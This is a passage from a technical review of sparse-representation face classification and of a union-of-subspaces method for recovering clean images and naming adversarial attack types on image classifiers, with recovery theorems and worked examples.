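Elhamifar and Vidal first compared the norms on artificial data. They drew 40 random four-dimensional subspaces of a 100-dimensional space, put four or eight random atoms in each, and combined atoms from a few blocks to make each signal. For each number of blocks, they ran 20,000 trials, using 200 dictionaries and 100 signals per dictionary.

With four atoms per block, the coefficient block norm performed much worse when a signal used more than three blocks, while the reconstruction block norm continued to work well with more blocks. The difference was smaller with redundant blocks of eight atoms. Measuring each block by its Euclidean length generally worked better than summing absolute values, which for the coefficients is the ordinary l1 norm.

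Classification needs only one block, and separating a signal from an attack ideally needs two, so both are within the range where the block norms succeeded. But random subspaces of this kind are typically about 70 degrees apart, much farther than the face subspaces in Extended Yale B.

To test the methods on faces, Elhamifar and Vidal drew 9, 18, 25 or 32 training images of each of the 38 people, classified the remaining photographs, and averaged the results over 20 random draws. The sparse methods did better than both nearest subspace and a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates classes by flat boundaries. The reconstruction block norm was almost always the most accurate. It recognised 5% to 10% more faces than the coefficient block norm when there were nine training images per person, but the methods performed similarly when there were many. The pattern was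 the same for all three ways of reducing the dimension.

Elhamifar and Vidal explain the weakness of nearest subspace partly by the small angles between the subspaces, since shadows and highlights can push a photograph towards a place where several subspaces nearly meet. They also say that nearest subspace ignores how the training images are distributed within a subspace. That can't explain their best result, because the reconstruction block norm that produced it also ignores the distribution, apart from any small added penalty. That norm's lead with nine images may have more to do with similar photographs. If few images cover some direction of a person's subspace, the coefficient block norm penalizes that direction heavily, while the reconstruction block norm does not.

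### The case against sparsity

In 2011 three groups questioned whether sparsity has much to do with these results.

Shi and colleagues used images of 100 people from AR, with 13 training and 13 test images of each person. Ordinary least squares, with no penalty on the coefficients, followed by the residual rule, recognised 95.9% of the test images, compared with 93.1% for the l1 method. On Extended Yale B, the figures were 98.9% and 96.6%. Finding the coefficients for all 1,300 AR test images took 2.7 seconds with least squares and 5,519 seconds with l1.

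They also questioned the assumption behind the method. If 13 images could span all the photographs of one person, the matrix of all 2,600 images would have a rank of at most 1,300, but its singular values show no drop there. The l1 coefficients were also not sparse until the researchers cut the number of equations to 300, which allows at most 300 nonzero coefficients anyway.

Wright and colleagues replied that the subspace model describes the images of one person, whereas the matrix mixes images of 100 people, some wearing scarves or sunglasses. When they took each person's 14 undisguised images separately, the singular values fell quickly. I think they are right on this point, because a matrix of many people's images needn't show a visible drop in its singular values if the images only approximately fit their subspaces.

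Their main complaint was that the accuracy comparison was uneven, because least squares used all 19,800 pixels while the l1 method used 300 random combinations of them. Wright and colleagues repeated the test at full resolution with five training images per person, on smiling, screaming and disguised faces. The l1 method recognised 80% of the faces, plain least squares 68.5%, and least squares with boxes 77.75%. The l1 method recognised 18 more of the 800 images than least squares with boxes, and each l1 solution took more than four minutes.

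Most of those test faces were partly covered, so the result mainly supports using the l1 norm for the errors. It is little evidence for using the l1 norm for the coefficients, which Shi and colleagues had criticized. The two groups disagree less than it seems. Shi and colleagues accept that an l1 norm on the errors can give robustness, and Wright and colleagues accept that the l2 norm is right for dense Gaussian errors. When Shi and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every pixel, least squares was more robust than l1, though it again used many more measurements.

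*Learning Locality-Constrained Collaborative Representation for Face Recognition* (2012) also notes that plain least squares needs more equations than unknowns to be competitive, while the theory behind the l1 method is for problems with fewer equations than unknowns. At full resolution, equations outnumber unknowns, so a norm on the coefficients has little effect on the solution.

### Using all classes together

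Zhang, Yang and Feng (2011), in *Sparse representation or collaborative representation*, tested the l2 norm on smaller problems, where some penalty is necessary. They minimised ‖y − Dc‖₂² + λ‖c‖₂², which has the solution

**c = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹Dᵀy**

The matrix in front of y is the same for every signal, so a computer has to work it out only once. They also divided each class's residual by the length of its coefficients, which improved the accuracy slightly. With 300 features per image, the recognition rates on undamaged faces were:

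| Method | Extended Yale B | AR |
|---|---|---|
| l1, all classes together | 97.9% | 93.3% |
| l2, all classes together | 97.9% | 93.7% |
| Least squares, each class separately | 95.9% | 76.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 91.6% | 71.3% |

The l1 method was slightly more accurate than the l2 method on AR with only 54 features, at 83.3% against 80.5%. On Extended Yale B, the l2 method was 1,636 times faster than the slowest l1 solver, but only 39 times faster than another l1 solver that was just as accurate.

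Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from using all classes together, which they call collaborative representation. There were only seven training images per person in the AR test, too few to span one person's photographs, and other people's faces can fill the gaps. They also give a geometric reason. Leaving aside the error that all classes share, a class's residual is proportional to

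**sin(angle between its share and the whole reconstruction) / sin(angle between its share and the sum of all other shares)**

A class therefore scores well if its share points in the same direction as the whole reconstruction and in a different direction from the rest. With only two classes, the denominator is the same for both, so it can't affect the ranking. That explains the equal ratios in the worked example. It also fits another of their experiments, in which they classified faces as male or female using 350 training images per class. Fitting the classes separately gave 94.9% accuracy with either an l1 or an l2 penalty, while fitting them together gave 93.7% with l2 and 92.3% with l1. Separate fitting without a penalty gave only 27.3%, probably because 350 images can span all 300 dimensions and rebuild any face exactly.

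Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit (2011), in *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?*, found that enforcing sparsity did not improve recognition on CIFAR-10 or on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs. Their experiments are less relevant here because they made the outputs of image filters sparse instead of using a dictionary of labelled training images. In a follow-up, Rigamonti, Lepetit and colleagues found that sparsity did help once they artificially introduced redundancy, which a dictionary with many similar photographs of each person already has.

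All these tests check only the label. Splitting an attacked input into a clean signal and a perturbation is harder, because both parts have to be right. An l2 penalty typically spreads the coefficients over nearly every block, as it did for the point (2, 2, 2) with the pole, the slanted line and the floor. The correct class may still have the smallest residual, but the part of the input attributed to it may not resemble the clean signal. The success of l2 on clean faces is therefore weak evidence that it would work on attacked inputs.

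### Sparsity without the l1 norm

Akhtar, Shafait and Mian (2015), in *Sparseness helps*, extended the analysis in favour of collaborative representation but found that sparsity also improves accuracy. They combined a dense representation with a sparse one and reported higher accuracy and less computation than the leading collaborative methods when classifying faces, objects and human actions.

Shen and colleagues kept the sparsity but replaced the l1 step. Their version picks the training examples that correlate most strongly with the signal, uses them to fit the signal by least squares, and chooses the class whose part of the fit makes the smallest angle with the signal. On Extended Yale B, it misclassified 40 of 2,414 photographs and took 73 seconds, while the l1 version misclassified 15 and took 1,102 seconds.

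They also tried data for which one subspace per class is a much less natural assumption. In one test, they sorted 1,382 Wikipedia articles into five categories using the links between them. The new version got 32.3% wrong and the l1 version 29.3%, whereas always guessing the largest category would get 69% wrong. On a network of 253 worm neurons in three classes, the new version did better, with 42.3% wrong compared with 48.6% for the l1 version.

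For networks, Shen and colleagues replaced the subspace assumption with the condition that link patterns are closer in angle within a group than between groups. They considered random networks in which the chance of a link depends only on the groups of the two members. They proved that, under the angle condition, the error rate of their version goes to the lowest possible value as the network grows. This gives some support to the idea that a class can dominate a representation without forming a subspace. It doesn't show that sparsity is unnecessary, because on the face data their rule keeps only about 310 training images, or 13% of them.

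## Building a dictionary of attacks

If the dictionary contains only clean images, the solver has to represent an attack using images from the wrong classes. The attack dictionary of Thaker and colleagues avoids this, but it helps only if a new attack is close to a combination of attacks already in the dictionary. Identifying the type of attack also requires that attacks of different types point in different directions.

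### Three attacks from one gradient

An attacker looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most without exceeding a cap ε. Finding the best one exactly is expensive for a deep network, so attackers often replace the loss with its linear approximation around the clean image x:

**L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ**

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and gᵀδ is the sum of each pixel's gradient entry times the change in that pixel. The best δ depends on the norm.

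- **l-infinity:** Each pixel can change by up to ε, whatever happens to the others. Every pixel should therefore change by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient entry, which gives δ = ε sign(g). This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).
- **l2:** The cap applies to the overall length. Among vectors of equal length, the one parallel to g has the largest product with it, so δ = ε g/‖g‖₂.
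- **l1:** The cap applies to the total change. One unit of change at pixel i raises the loss by the absolute value of gᵢ, so the attacker does best to put the whole ε on the pixel with the largest entry.

*Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) gives the general limit behind these formulas. No perturbation within the cap can change the linear approximation by more than ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual of the l-infinity norm is the l1 norm and vice versa, while the l2 norm is its own dual. For a three-pixel image with gradient (3, −1, 0.5) and a cap of 1, the three attacks reach these limits:

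| Attack | Perturbation | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (1, −1, 1) | 4.5 |
| l2 | (0.94, −0.31, 0.16) | 3.2 |
| l1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 |

PGD repeats such steps with a fresh gradient each time.

### The angles between attack types

Atoms have length one, so only the direction of an attack matters for the dictionary. The table below gives the angles between the three directions, first for the gradient (3, −1, 0.5) and then for a gradient with 784 entries drawn from a Gaussian distribution, one for each pixel of an MNIST-sized image. The angles are original calculations from the formulas above.

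| Pair | Cosine of the angle, for n pixels | (3, −1, 0.5) | 784 Gaussian entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 and l2 | largest absolute entry / ‖g‖₂ | 20° | about 83° |
| l2 and l-infinity | ‖g‖₁ / (√n ‖g‖₂) | 36° | about 37° |
| l1 and l-infinity | 1/√n | 55° | 88° |

In high dimensions, the l1 attack is almost perpendicular to the other two because it changes one pixel, while they change nearly all of them. The l2 and l-infinity attacks stay close together. The cosine of the angle between them is the gradient's mean absolute entry divided by its root mean square. For Gaussian entries, this ratio approaches √(2/π), or about 0.80, as the number of pixels grows. These two types should therefore be the hardest pair to tell apart. Wider angles between attacks would also make the recovery guarantee easier to satisfy.

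Real gradients are less regular. If four fifths of the entries were tiny but not zero and the rest were Gaussian, the angle between the l2 and l-infinity attacks would grow to 69 degrees. The l1 attack is less extreme in practice than its formula implies. With the cap of 10 used for MNIST, the formula gives a change of 10 in one pixel, but a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 can change by at most 1, so an attack that uses the whole cap has to change at least ten pixels. If the gradient entries are Gaussian and the attack changes the ten pixels with the largest entries, it is about 71 degrees from the l2 attack and 84 degrees from the l-infinity attack.

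### Filling the dictionary

Thaker and colleagues use PGD attacks as atoms, with a sparse version of PGD for the l1 norm. The construction works as follows:

1. Sample training images from each class.
2. Attack the trained network with each image, once under each norm.
3. Subtract the clean image from the attacked one, so that only the perturbation remains.
4. Write the perturbation as a column and divide it by its Euclidean length.
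5. Put it in the block for the clean image's class and the norm of the attack.

An l2 attack on a picture of a 3 goes into the block "3, l2", whichever digit the network mistakes it for. With 38 people and three norms, the dictionary for Extended Yale B has 114 attack blocks.

Dividing a perturbation by its length removes the strength of the attack. Shifting every pixel by 0.3 or by 0.1 in the same pattern produces the same atom, and the coefficient records the strength. This lets one dictionary represent attacks of several strengths, but it also means the model does not keep the recovered perturbation within the attacker's size limit.

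The atoms come from the network's gradients, so they depend on the network as well as the images. Anyone who retrains the network should rebuild the dictionary. If an attacker computes a perturbation on a different network and transfers it to this one, the atoms may represent it badly.

A wide angle between two attacks doesn't guarantee a wide angle between their blocks, because a block contains every linear combination of its atoms. Suppose a second training image of the same class has the gradient (−1, −1, 1.5). Adding it to the first image's gradient, (3, −1, 0.5), gives (2, −2, 2), which is parallel to the first image's l-infinity attack. The l2 block therefore represents that l-infinity attack exactly, although neither l2 attack is parallel to it. Large blocks can also be close by chance. Two random 200-dimensional subspaces of a 784-dimensional space typically have a smallest angle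 of about 29 degrees.

The structure of attacks also depends on how the network was trained. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) computed the main directions of a set of l2 attacks on an image network, ResNet-18, and measured how much of the l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks lay along each direction. After adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, all three types became concentrated in the top 250 directions and more aligned with one another. This should make attacks on such a network easier to represent with a dictionary but harder to tell apart by type.

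### Why a new attack might be a combination of old ones

If the attacked image is itself in the training set, one atom is enough. For a new image, Thaker and colleagues rely on the geometry of ReLU networks. A ReLU unit passes its input on if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. All images that switch the same units on and off form a region, and within a region the network is affine, meaning that it multiplies the image by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector:

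**f(x) = Pᵀx + q**

P has one column per class. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is

**g = Ps**

where s lists how much the loss changes with each class's output score. P is the same throughout the region, so every gradient there is a combination of its columns. Thaker and colleagues conclude that the gradient at a test image is a combination of the gradients at training images in the same region. They also assume that the training images in a region all belong to one class. If the region then contains a training image of the test image's class, they say, one block of the attack dictionary is enough to represent the attack.

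With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, this is correct. Let P₁ and P₂ be the columns of P. If the true class is 1 and the network gives class 2 a probability of p, then s = (−p, p) and

**g = p(P₂ − P₁)**

Only the length of the gradient varies within the region. All three one-step attacks depend only on its direction, so a single training image of class 1 supplies the exact atom for each. An image of class 2 in the same region would have a gradient in the opposite direction. Since coefficients can be negative, its attacks would fit equally well, and the attack block would give no evidence about the class.

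### Where the argument falls short

With three classes the gradient becomes p₂(P₂ − P₁) + p₃(P₃ − P₁), and its direction depends on the ratio of p₂ to p₃, the probabilities the network assigns to classes 2 and 3. Suppose that P₂ − P₁ is (3, −1, 0.5) and P₃ − P₁ is (−2, 3, 2.5), and that the region contains two training images of class 1. For the first image p₂ is much larger than p₃, and for the second p₃ is much larger than p₂. For the new image p₂ and p₃ are equal, so its gradient is proportional to the sum of the two vectors, (1, 2, 3).

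| Attack direction | First training image | Second training image | New image |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | (3, −1, 0.5) | (−2, 3, 2.5) | (1, 2, 3) |
| l-infinity | (1, −1, 1) | (−1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| l1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

One training image is not enough even for the l2 attack, which is 78 degrees from the first image's attack and 46 degrees from the second's but is an exact combination of the two. In general, an exact combination requires one fewer training image than there are classes, and the images' gradients must point in different enough directions. That means nine images for the digits and 37 of each person's 64 photographs for Extended Yale B.

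The other two attacks can't be approximated well even with both training images. Any combination of (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1) has first and second entries of opposite sign, so the best approximation to (1, 1, 1) has an error of 82%. The l1 attack is perpendicular to both of its atoms, so the error is 100%. Taking signs and picking the largest entry are nonlinear operations, so a result about combinations of gradients doesn't apply to attacks that use them.

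PGD causes a further problem because it takes several steps. If every step of an l2 attack stays in one region, the steps add up to another combination of the columns of P. But P changes when a step crosses into another region. Starting from a random point and clipping pixels to the permitted brightness range also add components unrelated to P.

This still assumes that the region contains training images. He, Lei and colleagues (2021) give strong reason to doubt that in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*. They counted how many regions the examples in a dataset occupied. If n examples occupy m regions, the redundancy ratio is (n − m)/n, which is zero when no two examples share a region. The ratio was almost zero for several well-trained architectures on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but near 1 for very narrow networks on MNIST.

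He and colleagues did not measure how often a test image shares a region with a training image. But if tens of thousands of training images almost never share a region with one another, a new image from the same source probably won't share one with any of them. Thaker and colleagues cite work showing that training can produce networks with large regions, but they trained their own with an ordinary cross-entropy loss. For digits, their argument works only if about nine training images of the right class lie in the same region as the test image, and probably none do.

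The attack dictionary could still work approximately. He et al. found that images of one class switch similar sets of units on and off. A nearest-neighbour classifier that used only these on-off patterns labelled at least 98.6% of MNIST digits correctly for each of five convolutional networks. Neighbouring regions may therefore have similar matrices P and similar gradients. I think this is a more plausible reason for the dictionary to work than shared regions, but it is an unproven assumption about the data.

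The fit of the attack blocks can be checked in the same way as that of the clean classes, by attacking images that were not used to build the dictionary and projecting each perturbation onto the block for its class and norm. Projecting a random direction in 784 dimensions onto a block of 200 atoms leaves an error of about 86%, so the error for the perturbations should be well below that. Repeating the projection with the blocks for the other two norms shows whether the attack types can be told apart.

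### Other ways to infer how an attack was made

Most other methods train a classifier on many examples of each attack. In *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022) prove for a toy problem that different types of perturbation follow different distributions and so can be distinguished. They use the predicted type to choose among classifiers, each trained against one type. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this method beat earlier defences by more than 5% against attacks under all three norms.

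An attacked image consists mostly of the original picture, so it helps to isolate the perturbation first. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to reconstruct the clean image and subtracted the result from the input. Their classifier labeled each image as clean or as one of five attacks. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, subtracted a JPEG-compressed copy of the image, reasoning that compression removes much of the perturbation. Their 17 labels covered one patch attack and four other attacks at four strengths each.

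| Accuracy in naming the attack | Attacked image only | With true perturbation | With estimated perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souri and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 57.5% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Souri and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 59.4% | 95.7% | 85.5% |
| Nicholson and Emanuele, ten ImageNet classes | 54.8% | 99.4% | 85.1% |

These results support separating the signal from the attack before identifying the attack. They also show that sparsity alone is not enough for a good separation. In one version, Nicholson and Emanuele used only a sample of the image's pixels to reconstruct it as a sparse combination of fixed patterns, and accuracy was just 55.4%.

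Small perturbations are the hardest to identify. When Nicholson and Emanuele added four weaker l2 attacks to their list, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 72.1% with perturbations estimated using JPEG, but was still 97.2% with the true perturbations. The weak attacks' perturbations evidently had distinctive features that the JPEG estimates did not preserve. *PRAT* (2023) reports the most confusion among NewtonFool, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks, whose nearly invisible perturbations are specific to each image.

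In *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021) got better results without estimating the perturbation. They used ImageNet images and two attacks, FGSM and PGD, each aimed at two different networks. They separated clean, FGSM and PGD images by counting how often each pair of brightness values occurs in adjacent pixels, with a mean average precision of 0.978 (1 is perfect). When the classifier also had to identify the target network, the best score was 0.907, with the unprocessed image as input.

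Their estimates of the attack's settings were less successful. The true number of PGD steps was 8, 12 or 16, and the best of their three methods had a root mean square error of 3.42 steps, slightly worse than the 3.27 from always answering 12. The estimates of PGD's step size were better than always guessing the middle value, with an error of 0.54 against 0.82.

Both of those attacks use the l-infinity norm, so telling them apart is a different task from identifying the norm. The closest comparison with SBSAD comes from Moayeri and Feizi (2021), in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*. They passed each image through a network that had learned general visual features without labels, then trained a linear classifier on the 2,048 numbers it produced. On images of house numbers, the classifier separated l2 from l-infinity PGD attacks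 with 60.6% accuracy after two examples of each and 81.5% after 50 (guessing gives 50%). SBSAD chooses among three norms on other datasets and is right only slightly more than half the time. With eight types of attack on ImageNet, Moayeri and Feizi's classifier was 27.1% accurate after five examples of each and 58.1% accurate after 100.

*Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2022) is closer in aim to the union-of-subspaces model, because it recovers both the clean image and the perturbation. Gong and colleagues trained a denoising network to produce a clean image that the classifier labels like the original, and a perturbation that causes the same mistake as the real one. The clean image met its condition for 85.7% of test images, and the perturbation for 80.4%. A denoiser trained only to match the pixels reached 42.8% and 72.0%,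 so a small pixel error does not guarantee that the recovered image has the right class. When the attacker knew the denoiser and designed the attack to withstand it, the figures for Gong and colleagues' denoiser fell to 36.3% and 57.1%.

More recent work has extended attack naming to other kinds of data. *ReLATE+* (2025) deals with time series and makes the task easier by sorting attacks into two broad groups: those that follow the gradient directly, such as FGSM, and those that search for the decision boundary or solve a separate optimisation problem. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) studies network intrusion detection systems. Its classifier named the attack correctly for 97% of the samples, with perfect scores on PGD and three other attacks. But every test attack was of a type seen in training, and the paper warns against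 treating the result as evidence about unseen attacks.

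## When the right class and attack type are guaranteed

Even if the data fit the model exactly, the solver can pick the wrong blocks, because it minimizes the block norm and a mixture of wrong blocks sometimes has a lower norm than the right ones. The recovery theorems give conditions that rule this out. Most of them find an upper bound on the norm for the right blocks and a lower bound on the norm for the wrong blocks, then require the upper bound to be smaller than the lower bound.

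### Disjointness and coherence

Elhamifar and Vidal start with a single dictionary. For signals made from one block, no method can work unless the subspaces are disjoint, since a signal on a shared line could belong to either class. Signals made from k blocks need a stricter condition, that vectors from 2k different subspaces can sum to zero only if they are all zero. Otherwise, moving half of the vectors to the other side of the equation would give two different sets of k blocks that produce the same signal.

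Uniqueness alone doesn't ensure that the convex program finds the right blocks. In their main theorem, Elhamifar and Vidal prove that the program recovers every signal with a unique k-block representation if and only if every set of k blocks meets a condition. For any nonzero vector x that both the k blocks and the remaining blocks can produce, the k blocks must be able to produce x with a lower objective value than the remaining blocks can.

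The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a signal comes from the right k blocks, but the program's solution also uses wrong ones. Let x be what the wrong blocks contribute. The signal and the right blocks' contribution both lie in the span of the right subspaces, so their difference x does too. By the condition, the right blocks can produce x with a lower objective value than the wrong blocks. Using them instead lowers the total, since by the triangle inequality, adding new coefficients to the existing ones gives an objective value no greater than the sum of the two. The original solution was therefore not optimal. Conversely, if the wrong blocks can produce some x with the same or a lower objective value, then x itself is a signal on which the program can fail.

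The theorem covers both the coefficient block norm and the reconstruction block norm, but nobody can check it for every x. Elhamifar and Vidal therefore derive a stricter condition that takes only a few matrix computations:

**(2k − 1) μ < 1**

where μ is the largest subspace coherence between any two blocks. This version covers only the program that minimises the reconstruction block norm. For k = 1 it reduces to μ < 1, so disjoint subspaces are enough. The reason is simple: vectors that add up to x have lengths that total at least the length of x, and the right block alone attains this minimum. Other blocks could match it only if their vectors all pointed along x, which disjointness forbids.

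A signal plus an attack uses two blocks, so the condition becomes μ < 1/3, which requires every pair of subspaces to be more than 70.5 degrees apart. A refinement sums one subspace's coherences with several others instead of multiplying the largest coherence, but it still requires every pair to be more than 60 degrees apart. The face subspaces in Extended Yale B are only 10 to 20 degrees apart, far below both thresholds. But the first condition is pessimistic. It requires 78 degrees for three blocks, while in Elhamifar and Vidal's simulations the reconstruction block norm worked well with more than three blocks, using random subspaces that were typically about 70 degrees apart.

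SBSC and SBSAD minimise the coefficient block norm, which needs a stricter condition. If each block's atoms are linearly independent, it is

**(2k − 1) μ < (1 − ε) / (1 + ε)**

where ε measures how far the atoms within a block are from perpendicular. It is zero for perpendicular atoms and 0.985 for two photographs that are 10 degrees apart. With such a pair in the dictionary, the right side is only 0.0077, so even for k = 1 the subspaces must be within half a degree of perpendicular to one another.

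That figure is extreme, but bunched atoms do cause failures. Suppose class A has the atoms (0.996, 0.087, 0) and (0.996, −0.087, 0), which are 10 degrees apart. Classes B and C have one atom each, (0, 0.5, 0.866) and (0, 0.5, −0.866). The subspaces are well separated, since those of B and C are 60 degrees from A's plane and from each other. The signal (0, 1, 0) lies in A's plane, but A can produce it only with coefficients of 5.7 and −5.7, which give a coefficient block norm of 8.1. B's and C's atoms add up to the signal with a norm of only 2, so the program uses them and sets A's block to zero. Minimizing the reconstruction block norm correctly selects A, because that norm is 1 for A and 2 for B and C together.

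### How well the atoms cover their subspace

A's atoms are bunched around one line and cover the rest of the plane poorly. Other research measures such coverage directly, for the plain l1 norm. It goes back to *A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers* (Soltanolkotabi and Candès, 2011), which studies how to sort unlabelled points into subspaces.

The convex hull of one class's atoms and their negatives is the set of all their weighted averages. It contains exactly the vectors that the class can produce using coefficients with an l1 norm of at most 1. The factor by which the hull must be scaled to just touch a signal is the smallest l1 norm with which the class can produce that signal. In their 2012 work on clustering, Elhamifar and Vidal describe recovery in terms of expanding hulls. A class's hull must reach every point it shares with the span of the other classes before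 the hull of the other classes' atoms does.

Two numbers give a simple test for whether recovery is certain. The inradius r is the radius of the largest ball that fits in the class's hull, within its subspace. Any signal of length 1 in that subspace can therefore be built from the class's atoms with an l1 norm of at most 1/r. The subspace incoherence ν is the largest inner product between a wrong atom and any vector of length 1 in the subspace. Despite its name, a high value means that the wrong atoms resemble the class. Each unit of l1 norm on wrong atoms contributes at most ν in the signal's direction, so building the signal from wrong atoms alone takes an l1 norm of at least 1/ν. Recovery is certain if ν < r, the noise-free condition that Elhamifar and colleagues take as their starting point. In the example, A's hull is a thin rectangle with r = 0.087, while ν is 0.5, far above r, so the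 test does not guarantee recovery.

*Subspace-Sparse Representation* (You and Vidal, 2015) turns these lengths into angles. The covering radius is the largest angle between any direction in the subspace and the nearest atom or its negative. Its cosine is the inradius, so A's covering radius is 85 degrees. Recovery is certain if the covering radius is smaller than the angle between the subspace and every wrong atom. You and Vidal prove this for l1 minimisation and for orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that picks one atom at a time. In the example, the threshold is exact for l1. If B's and C's atoms tilt away from A's plane, they still represent (0, 1, 0) with a smaller l1 norm than A's atoms do until they are 85 degrees from the plane.

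For other arrangements, the condition is stricter than necessary, because a wrong atom does harm only near the directions that the right atoms cover badly. You and Vidal identify finitely many "dual points" and prove that wrong atoms need only be farther from these points than the covering radius. If a plane has two perpendicular atoms, the covering radius is 45 degrees and the dual points lie on the two diagonals. A wrong atom above a diagonal must therefore be more than 45 degrees from the plane, but one directly above a right atom does no harm however close it is, because the right atom can always represent that direction with a smaller coefficient.

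The probability that random atoms meet the dual-point condition rises with the number of pixels, falls with the dimension of the subspace, and approaches 1 as the number of atoms grows. This result applies to subspaces with at most √(D/2) dimensions, where D is the number of pixels, so up to 19 dimensions for a digit with 784 pixels. It also assumes that the wrong atoms are spread uniformly over all directions, whereas photographs of other people's faces point in much the same direction as the right ones.

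*A Nullspace Property for Subspace-Preserving Recovery* (Kaba, You and colleagues, 2021) replaces these sufficient tests with an exact one. The part of the wrong atoms' hull that lies in the class's subspace must be strictly inside the class's own hull. In the example, the hull of B and C reaches 0.5 along the direction of the signal and A's hull reaches only 0.087, so the test fails. Kaba and colleagues say that a tight characterisation was missing from the literature, although Elhamifar and Vidal had already stated an "if and only if" condition. Their reduction of the test to a finite set of points is more clearly new, though computing those points can still be slow. Their theorem is about the plain l1 norm, so it doesn't apply directly to the block norm that the attack method uses.

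These conditions cover every signal in a subspace. Guarantees also exist for subspaces that intersect, but they can't cover signals in the intersection.

### Signal plus attack

Thaker and colleagues extend the covering-radius approach to two dictionaries and to the coefficient block norm. Their problem is easier than general block-sparse recovery in one respect, because few pairs of blocks can be right. An attacked image of class i combines signal block i with a block of attacks on class i. Ten digits and three attack types give 10 signal blocks and 30 attack blocks, so only 30 of the 780 possible pairs can be right. But the solver also has to separate signals from attacks, and one attack type from another.

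Let the true class be i and the true attack type j. Thaker and colleagues compare the lowest objective value for producing the input x′ from signal block i and attack block (i, j) alone with the lowest value for producing it from wrong blocks alone. By their Proposition 5.1, the program recovers the class and the attack type for all such inputs if and only if the first value is always lower. The proof again uses a swap argument. They also require the correct signal and attack subspaces to be disjoint.

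To turn this into a geometric condition, they adapt the notion of an angle to blocks. For a direction v, take the cosines of the angles between v and the m atoms of a block, and find their root mean square. The angular distance from v to a set of blocks is the angle whose cosine is the largest of these values:

**cos θ(v) = max over blocks b of ‖D[b]ᵀv‖₂ / √m, with v of length 1**

The definition assumes that all blocks have the same number of atoms. The covering radius γ is the largest angular distance to the two right blocks from any direction in the space they span together. Recovery succeeds if γ is smaller than the angular distance from every direction in that space to the wrong blocks (Theorem 5.5).

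The proof uses convex duality. Scale all atoms by 1/√m, which leaves the ranking of the solutions unchanged. Then assign a price to each pixel, positive or negative, and call the list of prices w. The value of an image is wᵀx′. Suppose the prices are such that no block can produce more than one unit of value for each unit of coefficient length. The value of x′ is then a lower bound on the cost of producing it, and strong duality says that the best prices make this bound equal to the cost. The argument has three steps:

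1. Limit the cost of the right blocks. Only the part of w inside their joint span affects the value of x′. If that part has length L, the definition of γ says that one of the two blocks produces at least L cos γ of value per unit of coefficients. The prices allow at most 1, so L is at most 1/cos γ. The right blocks therefore cost at most ‖x′‖/cos γ.
2. Limit the cost of the wrong blocks. If they produce x′, take the inner product of their sum with the direction of x′. A unit of coefficients in any wrong block contributes at most cos θ, so the total cost is at least ‖x′‖/cos θ.
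3. Compare the two. If γ is smaller than θ, cos γ is larger than cos θ, so the right blocks are cheaper. Proposition 5.1 then gives recovery.

The link in the first step between the covering radius and the length of w comes from *Basis Pursuit and Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Subspace-preserving Recovery* (Robinson, Vidal and You, 2019), which proves the version for ordinary sparse recovery.

### Why the attack is harder to name than the class

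Thaker and colleagues give no numerical example, so the numbers here are original calculations. Suppose the signal subspace has nine dimensions, as for faces under changing light, and the attack subspace is a single line perpendicular to it. Every block has the same number of atoms, spread evenly over its subspace.

After the scaling, an evenly spread block with d dimensions needs a coefficient norm of √d for each unit of length it produces, because the more dimensions its atoms cover, the fewer of them point in any particular direction. The norm per unit length is therefore 3 for the signal block and 1 for the attack block. The input of length 1 that needs the largest total norm has a signal part of length 0.95 and an attack part of length 0.32. Its total is √10, or 3.16, so the covering radius is the angle whose cosine is 1/3.16, which is 71.6 degrees.

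A wrong class that also has nine dimensions has the same penalty weight of 3. If it lies at an angle α from the right pair's space, the penalty for producing the input from it is at least 3/cos α, which exceeds 3.16 once α is more than 18.4 degrees. The penalty for a wrong attack block with one dimension can be as low as 1/cos α, so the block has to be more than 71.6 degrees away for its penalty to be sure to exceed 3.16.

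| Wrong block | Angle from the right pair's space | Lowest possible cost | Above 3.16? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class, nine dimensions | 10° | 3.05 | No |
| Class, nine dimensions | 30° | 3.46 | Yes |
| Attack, one dimension | 37° | 1.25 | No |
| Attack, one dimension | 60° | 2.00 | No |
| Attack, one dimension | 80° | 5.76 | Yes |

Identifying the attack type is harder than identifying the class because the solver penalizes an attack block a third as much as a class block. A wrong attack block must therefore fit much worse before the solver is guaranteed to reject it. The l2 and l-infinity attacks on a Gaussian gradient are about 37 degrees apart, which is too close for Theorem 5.5 to guarantee that the solver distinguishes them.

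The difference depends partly on block size. If the signal blocks had nine times as many atoms as the attack blocks, both would carry the same penalty, and the proof with adjusted scaling would require 45 degrees for wrong classes and wrong attacks alike. This would ease the requirement for attacks but raise the one for classes from 18.4 to 45 degrees. Faces that are 10 to 20 degrees apart could hardly meet the 18.4-degree threshold and would certainly fail the 45-degree one.

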